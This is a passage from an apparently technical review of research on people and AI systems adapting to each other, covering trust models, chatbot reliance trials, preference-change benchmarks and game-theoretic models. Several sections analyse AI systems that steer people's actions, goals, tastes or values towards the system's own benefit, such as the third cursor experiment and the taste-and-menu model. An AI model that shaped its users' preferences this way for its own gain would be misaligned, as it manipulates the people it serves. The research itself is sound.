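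The hidden state was the person's trust in the robot, either high or low. Trust is closer to a belief than to a value, but it fits a broad definition of θ because it affects how people evaluate the robot's actions. The researchers fitted the model to data from 33 people, with 71 trials each. Their algorithm estimates how likely each hidden state is at each trial, uses those estimates to revise the model's probabilities, and repeats.

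By these estimates, people let the robot continue on hard trials 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low. On easy trials the figures were 100% and 97%, so easy trials reveal almost nothing about trust. The estimated effects of hard trials, with standard errors in percentage points, were as follows:

| What happened on a hard trial | Chance that low trust became high | Chance that high trust became low |
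|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded alone | 64% (± 27) | 0% (± 4) |
| The robot failed, or the person interrupted | 12% (± 30) | 33% (± 7) |
| The robot asked for help | 13% (± 17) | 0% (± 6) |

Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help can repair trust. Their estimate of 13% is smaller than its standard error, so the data are also consistent with no effect. There was little evidence about how people recover from low trust because low trust was uncommon.

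They then used the model to plan. The team scored 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, 1 when it asked for help, 0 when the person interrupted and −4 when the robot failed. The best policy was to ask for help on hard trials unless the probability of high trust was above about 73%. In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this policy and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-based policy and 69 with the one that never asked (p = 0.0007), and people also reported more trust after working with the trust-based policy.

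The robot could benefit from this rule without influencing trust. It succeeded on 75% of hard trials, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Allowing for interruptions, an attempt was worth about 1.18 points when trust was high and 0.54 when it was low. Asking was always worth 1 point, so attempting was better whenever the probability of high trust was above 73%, even if we ignore later effects on trust. The model may therefore have helped mainly by predicting when people would interrupt.

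### Experiments that follow people for weeks

Trials with chatbots can measure slower changes if researchers ask about the same preferences before and after. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a 28-day study of 981 people. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the study cannot show what would have happened without a chatbot.

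Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments that show how much the comparison group matters. People recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them, regardless of their choice, to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, participants chose a partner for future conversations of this kind.

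| Conversation partner | Number of people | Chose AI beforehand | Chose AI for the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 415 | 62% | 46% |

The final gap of about 25 points shows that the partner affected people's later choices. But most of it comes from people who talked to a human and then became less likely to choose AI. Those who talked to an AI changed little on balance. Readers who saw only the final column could easily conclude that five minutes with a chatbot had led a quarter of its users to switch to AI. The two questions also differed slightly, since one was about a particular experience and the other about future ones.

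In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to emotional or political conversations. Emotional conversations were more engaging at first, but this advantage faded over the month. Their effect on reliance, which includes wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, grew from 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Relationship-seeking chatbots showed a similar pattern, with people enjoying them less over time while becoming more attached to them. A model fitted only to ratings would miss the increase in reliance, so θ needs separate variables for how much people like a chatbot and how much they want to return to it.

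Few trials include people who carry on as usual, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier five-week study that did. Researchers encouraged 89 people to use a chatbot socially for at least ten minutes a day and told another 60 to use the internet and AI as they normally would. The paper also reports that, in the four-week ChatGPT trial, people who talked to the chatbot for longer were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer conversations, just as Alice's worry led to more soothing.

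### How well assistants notice a change

An assistant can also fail to act on a change in preference that the person has stated. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das et al., 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on conversations with simulated users whose preferences were established, uncertain or revised. For example, a user might say she likes savoury food, later mention exploring bakeries, and then say she has come to enjoy sweet things.

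The researchers first asked people which kinds of reply they preferred in each situation. When a preference was established, 90% preferred a reply that acted on it directly. When it was uncertain or had been revised, fewer than 10% did. Most preferred the assistant to ask, check or offer alternatives, or to adjust to the new information after a revision. The models then either wrote their own replies or chose from four candidates, two of which were acceptable.

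| Evidence about the preference | Models' own replies that mainly acted on a stated preference | Own replies with an acceptable approach | Acceptable choices from four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 83% | 83% | 90% |
| Uncertain | 59% | 37% | 82% |
| Revised | 52% | 48% | 84% |

The models could usually recognise a good reply but often did not write one. When the researchers told them which approach to take, they followed it 95% of the time, so the main difficulty was choosing the approach. Giving them a history of the user's preferences did not reliably help. The best model, GPT-5.4, took an acceptable approach in 62% of uncertain cases and 68% of revised ones. Newer models may do better, and Dey and colleagues found that targeted training reduced the problem.

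*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can use changing preferences to carry out tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. Its 56 simulated users have more than 2,000 preferences, some of which appear, disappear or change between tasks. The agents must infer these preferences from old conversations and records of browsing and orders, many of which are irrelevant. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed about 50% of tasks with the full history and 45% when it had to rely on its own notes.

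These scores reflect more than the ability to notice change. Even when Chen and colleagues gave the agents the correct current preferences, the best agent completed only a little over half the tasks. The agents also did worse on later tasks, but by then they had more history to search as well as more changes to track.

In both benchmarks, the researchers planned the preference changes in advance, so the assistant cannot cause or prevent them. The tests therefore measure how well an assistant responds to preference changes, not whether it can tell when it has caused them.

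## Games in which people and AI systems adapt to each other

A transition function estimated from logs describes how people responded to the systems they had at the time. In a DR-MDP, this function stays the same whatever policy the assistant follows. That is reasonable if Alice reacts to her assistant out of habit. But if she works out what the assistant is likely to do and plans around it, she becomes a second player in a game. A new policy can then change how she responds, and the old estimates may no longer apply.

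Suppose the assistant draws up a meal plan for Alice every week. It can work quickly or carefully, and she can accept the plan or check it first. Each cell lists Alice's payoff first and the assistant's second.

| | Assistant is quick | Assistant is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Alice accepts | 2, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Alice checks | 1, −1 | 3, 0 |

Checking always lowers Alice's payoff by 1, and careful work raises it by 2. The assistant does best by working quickly if she accepts and carefully if she checks.

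A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Here, Alice accepts and the assistant is quick, which gives them 2 and 3. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side (the leader) commits to a choice first, and the other (the follower) makes its best response. If Alice leads, she commits to checking, the assistant responds with careful work, and she gets 3 instead of 2. With u_H and u_A for the two payoffs, the definitions are

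Nash: h* maximises u_H(h, a*), and a* maximises u_A(h*, a)

Stackelberg, with the person leading: h maximises u_H(h, B(h)), where B(h) is the assistant's best response to h

Leading helps Alice only if the assistant believes her commitment. Once she has a careful plan, she would gain 1 by not checking it, and an assistant that predicts this goes back to making quick plans.

### Who leads and who follows

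Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested such predictions on 60 people whom they recruited online, with 20 in each of three experiments. Each person moved a cursor to set a number, h, and tried to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. A learning algorithm set a second number, m, which the person could not see. The height of the bar depended on both numbers through a cost function that the researchers had chosen. The machine had a different cost function:

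½m² + h² − hm

The machine's best response to any h is m = h, and the person's best response to any m is h = m/3 − 2/15. Both equations hold at h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium. The table gives the costs computed from the two functions at this outcome and three others, where lower is better.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
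| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly predicts how the other responds | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's ideal | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted m in small steps that lowered its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest setting, it kept m at −0.2, and people's best choice of h was also −0.2. At the fastest, m copied h almost at once, so people in effect set both numbers to the same value, and the best value for them was 0.2. People's actions fitted the Nash equilibrium at the slowest speed and the Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest, where the machine's quick adaptation made it the follower and helped the person.

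In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to its policy and chose the best policy given that estimate. Over ten rounds, the policies moved significantly towards the equilibrium in which both sides predict each other correctly. The change in people's actions was not statistically significant.

In the third experiment, which is the most worrying, the machine changed which action was best for people, who still responded sensibly to the bar in front of them. The machine followed a rule of the form m = Lh, tried two slightly different values of L in each round, and moved towards the one with the lower cost to itself. When L = 1, a person does best at h = 0.2, but when L = 5/11, the same person does best at h = 0, which is also the best value for the machine. After ten rounds, the machine's costs were statistically indistinguishable from the lowest possible, although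 L had not quite reached its predicted value.

The formula for the bar never changed, so in DR-MDP terms the machine did not influence anyone's reward. But an observer who inferred preferences from cursor positions alone might have concluded that people no longer preferred 0.2.

A similar technique can also benefit the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave the person and the machine the same cost function but told the machine nothing about it. The machine alternated between two policies. When it kept its action, m, fixed, the person's response showed which value of their own action, h, they preferred. When it varied m in response to h, the person could steer it towards the m they preferred. In theory, once the machine has the right h, its error in m halves with every round.

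With 80 people and eight starting points, the machine's estimates quickly approached the person's optimum. The method also worked in three groups of 20 with more complicated actions. Isa and colleagues call the prescribed cost function a key limitation, since nobody had to find out what the participants wanted. The method also requires the optimum to stay fixed during the search, which took a little over three minutes in the simplest version.

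### Teaching the assistant

Those participants only had to keep a circle small, and the machine learned from their responses. Someone who understands how an assistant learns can also choose actions based on what those actions will reveal to it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies games in which this works immediately.

In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, with the person going first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1. Only the person knows which shape they want.

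A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if they were working alone. Someone who wants A would then always place a block at the side, while someone who wants B could start with either block and would choose the side half the time. If b is the robot's initial probability for A, its probability after it sees a side block is

b / [b + ½(1 − b)] = 2b / (1 + b)

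With b = 0.2, this is one third. The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person placed a block on top instead, the robot would conclude that they want B. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants A cannot get it, however rational the robot assumes they are.

The person and the robot can solve this by anticipating each other. Someone who wants B can place a block on top, which removes all doubt, so a side block becomes the natural signal for A. After one block, a robot that expects this reasoning is certain which shape the person wants, whatever it believed before, and the pair earns the full 2 points for either shape.

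If the robot never made mistakes, a person who wanted A and faced the original robot would expect 0 points from either block and have no reason to prefer the side. The method therefore has the person imagine a robot that sometimes makes mistakes. A mistake gives 2 points after a side block but −2 after a top block, so the person prefers the side.

The paper proves that one round of such reasoning reaches an optimal pair of strategies if every goal has its own signals and signalling never requires a worse action. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. Many tasks will not meet these conditions, because one action often has to stand for several goals.

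The robot may also be wrong about the person. Suppose b = 0.2 is accurate and people act as if alone. The robot that reads actions as signals then earns 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, because it misreads half of the people who want B. The ordinary robot earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The paper responds that a robot that reads actions as signals gives people more control over the result, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This is a good argument when someone uses an assistant every day and can learn to direct it, but a weaker one when they are using it for the first time.

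### A robot that insists

Sometimes the robot may know better than the person, and then it could teach the person. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) studied people who used a joystick to direct a robot arm as it cleared two bottles from a table. In their bounded-memory adaptation model, people respond only to the last few steps. If the robot seems to be heading for a different bottle from the one they want, they switch to the robot's goal with probability α and otherwise keep their own.

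The robot cannot see α, which the researchers call the person's adaptability, and has to infer it along with the person's current goal. If the robot initially considers the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally likely, its average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after the person clearly resists once, and to about 0.17 after they resist again.

The robot earned 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 points for each step of apparent disagreement. Three steps of disagreement therefore nearly cancelled the one-point advantage of the better bottle, so it made sense for the robot to insist briefly and then give in if the person was stubborn.

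In the experiment, 51 participants each did the task three times. Each person chose which bottle they wanted the robot to take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice.

| Robot's policy | People | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Always went to the better bottle | 18 | It ignored the person's choice |
| Followed the person's preference | 17 | 15 kept their own choice in all three trials |
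| Adapted to how adaptable the person seemed | 16 | 12 switched to the robot's choice at least once, and 9 did so in the last trial |

People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the one that ignored them, rating their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average. They did not trust it significantly more or less than the robot that always followed them, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern of better team performance and comparable trust in experiments on joint manipulation and on people and robots moving around each other.

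The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and the researchers decided which was better after hearing the person's choice. The experiment therefore shows that people often yield to an insistent robot and still trust it, but it does not test whether the robot's judgment deserved that trust. A robot with a bad goal could use the same policy.

### Shaping a partner's later strategy

Nikolaidis and colleagues gave their robot a model of the person with one main unknown, α. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), Xie and colleagues instead had an agent learn its model of its partner from repeated interactions. A neural network turns the last interaction into a few numbers that describe the partner's strategy, and the agent uses them to anticipate the next interaction. The agent learns to maximise its reward over many interactions, so it can accept a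 lower reward now if this leads the partner to a strategy that lets the agent earn more later.

For example, suppose Alice checks a meal plan if the previous one was quick, because she discovered its mistakes during the week, and accepts it if the previous one was careful. An assistant that considers only the present week makes a quick plan whenever she accepts and a careful one whenever she checks. Over ten weeks, starting with a week in which she accepts, it earns 15 and Alice earns 25. An assistant that plans ahead makes careful plans for nine weeks, to keep her accepting, and a quick one in the last. It earns 21 and she earns 38.

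Shaping Alice's strategy benefits her here, whereas shaping the person's strategy in the third cursor experiment benefited only the machine. The same learning method can produce either result, depending on how the two sides' payoffs are related.

### Changing a strategy and changing a reward

Alice's payoff table stays the same throughout those ten weeks. The assistant affects her strategy, which is her rule for acting given what she expects the assistant to do, but not her reward, which is how she evaluates the results. If she learned for certain that every future plan would be careful, she would stop checking at once. But if the assistant had made her fonder of burgers, news about its future behaviour would not change how much she liked them.

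To test whether a person's reward has changed or only their strategy, a researcher could change what the person expects and see whether their old behaviour returns. But people can keep using a strategy after the system they learned it from is gone, because it works or because they know no other, so persistent behaviour is weak evidence of a changed reward. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, one generation of players learned a task from machine players. Their moves resembled the machine's more than the moves of players in all-human populations did, and the difference was still there in the fourth generation.

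The choice of model can make a change in behaviour look like a change in reward. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people did a tracking task with a robot's help, switching between active and passive phases according to on-screen instructions. The robot's software modelled each person as minimising a cost function and estimated its weights. The estimated weight on position rose for about 15 seconds at the start of an active phase and then levelled off, and it dropped quickly in a passive one. If a person's reward is whatever a reward-learning method would output, as Carroll and colleagues define it, these people changed their rewards twice in two minutes, though it is more natural to say that they followed instructions.

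### A taste and a menu that adapt to each other

Both sides can also adapt in a way that does change the reward, even if neither looks ahead. Let x be a diner's taste, on a scale where 0 is her original taste and 1 is the dish that is cheapest to provide. Every round, an AI system serves a dish, a, that minimises

(a − x)² + 0.25(a − 1)²

The first term is the mismatch with her present taste, and the second, with a weight of 0.25, represents cost. The best compromise is a = 0.8x + 0.2. Her taste then moves 20% of the way towards what she was served:

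x′ = x + 0.2(a − x) = x + 0.04(1 − x)

Her taste therefore moves 4% of the way towards the cheapest dish each round. A variant also pulls it 4% of the way back towards her original taste each round, so that x′ = x + 0.04(1 − x) − 0.04x.

| Rounds | Taste without a pull back | Taste with a 4% pull back |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

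The system never plans to change her taste. It optimizes only for the present round, so limiting its planning horizon would not help. It gives her taste four times as much weight as cost. Reducing the weight on cost to 0.05 slows the change, and x reaches only 0.38 after 50 rounds, but if nothing pulls her taste back, it still ends up at 1.

Her feedback would not reveal the problem, because the mismatch with her taste at the time shrinks from 0.2 in the first round to about 0.03 after 50 rounds. The mismatch with her original taste grows from 0.2 to about 0.9 over the same period. Judged by real-time reward, the service would seem to keep improving, while judged by initial reward it would seem to keep getting worse.

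With the pull back, the process stops at x = 0.5, where the system serves a = 0.6. This point has the form of a Nash equilibrium. If the system always served the same dish a, her taste would settle at 5a/6, which works like a best response even though she doesn't choose it. The system's best response to a taste x is to serve 0.8x + 0.2. Both rules are satisfied only at x = 0.5 and a = 0.6.

A system that knew how her taste would settle could act as a Stackelberg leader. Its best constant dish is 0.9, which brings her taste to 0.75 and cuts the system's long-run loss per round from 0.05 to 0.025. Planning ahead therefore strengthens the system's influence on her taste, but much of that influence occurs without any planning.

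The diner could also look ahead and, if the system relies on what she tells it, report a taste of −0.25. The system then serves 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 = 0, which is what she originally liked, and her taste never changes. This works until the system learns that she exaggerates and corrects for it.

### Assistants and changing social norms

In that loop, a pull towards the past protects the diner. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a population in which the assistants supply the pull, and there it does harm. Each user has values V, and each assistant has a model M of those values. E stands for the values that best suit current social conditions, and it drifts over time. Leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, the rules are

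V′ = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

M′ = M + λ(V − M)

The α here is not the α of the robot experiment. It measures how strongly the assistant draws the user towards its model of them, w how quickly users learn from their surroundings, and λ how quickly the assistant updates. Because M follows V with a delay, the assistant draws people back towards who they recently were. If E moves steadily by v per step, users end up behind it by

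(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

With the paper's default values (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 without the assistant's influence. An assistant that updated five times as fast would reduce the lag to 0.048.

Users have little reason to notice that they and the assistant are both falling behind. They decide whether to rely on the assistant by how well M matches V, and that gap is only v/λ, or 0.02, however strong the assistant's pull. By the paper's formula, they use it 99.8% of the time. The paper calls this a trust trap, because the assistant fits its user closely while both fall behind. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape by hiding even this small gap.

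Sudden changes in E have a larger effect. In a simulated run of 150 steps, users with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) stayed far from E and kept using their assistants. The equations for a single user suggest that even these users would slowly recover, at least if E then stayed constant. With the other settings at their defaults, the remaining distance from E eventually halves about every 32 steps at α = 0.1 and every 89 at α = 0.5, compared with every 14 without the assistant.

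Social conditions may depend on what people value, so in an extension of the model, E also moves towards the population's average values. If it does so at a rate of 0.05 per step, with the other settings at their defaults, society changes at a third of the speed that outside events alone would produce. Without the assistants' pull, the fraction would be a half. The paper calls this double stagnation.

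All these losses depend on treating E as the right standard. The paper acknowledges that it does not distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, which a pull towards older values could protect against. Its proposed remedy has the same problem, because it weakens the assistant's pull and speeds up its learning when a user's values are far from E, so someone has to estimate E first. In DR-MDP terms, treating E as the standard means using a privileged reward whose θ* changes over time.

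### Which models let the reward change

The assistant cannot change the person's reward in the standard assistance game or in the repeated version that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study. The other models differ in what the assistant can change.

| Model | What the person adapts | Can the AI system change the person's reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor games of Chasnov and colleagues and Isa and colleagues | Their actions | No, the researchers set it |
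| Block building in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* | The signals they send | No, the goal is fixed |
| Robot arm of Nikolaidis and colleagues | Their current goal | Partly: the goal can change, but the points for each bottle cannot |
| Partner shaping by Xie and colleagues | Their next strategy | The model does not represent the partner's reward |
| Taste and menu | Their taste | Yes |
| *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* | Their values | Yes, but E determines the score |

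The robot arm is the hardest case to classify. The rule for how the person's goal changes has the same form as influence on θ, because the robot's action helps determine the next goal. But a participant who gave in may have wanted a clear table all along and not cared much which bottle went first.

In the games where people reason about the AI system, their rewards are fixed, while in the population model their values change but they only react to the assistant, without anticipating how it will affect them. Alice did anticipate this when she asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. A model of her request would need a person who foresees a change in her own reward and acts to prevent it, and an assistant that can distinguish such a request from an ordinary food preference.
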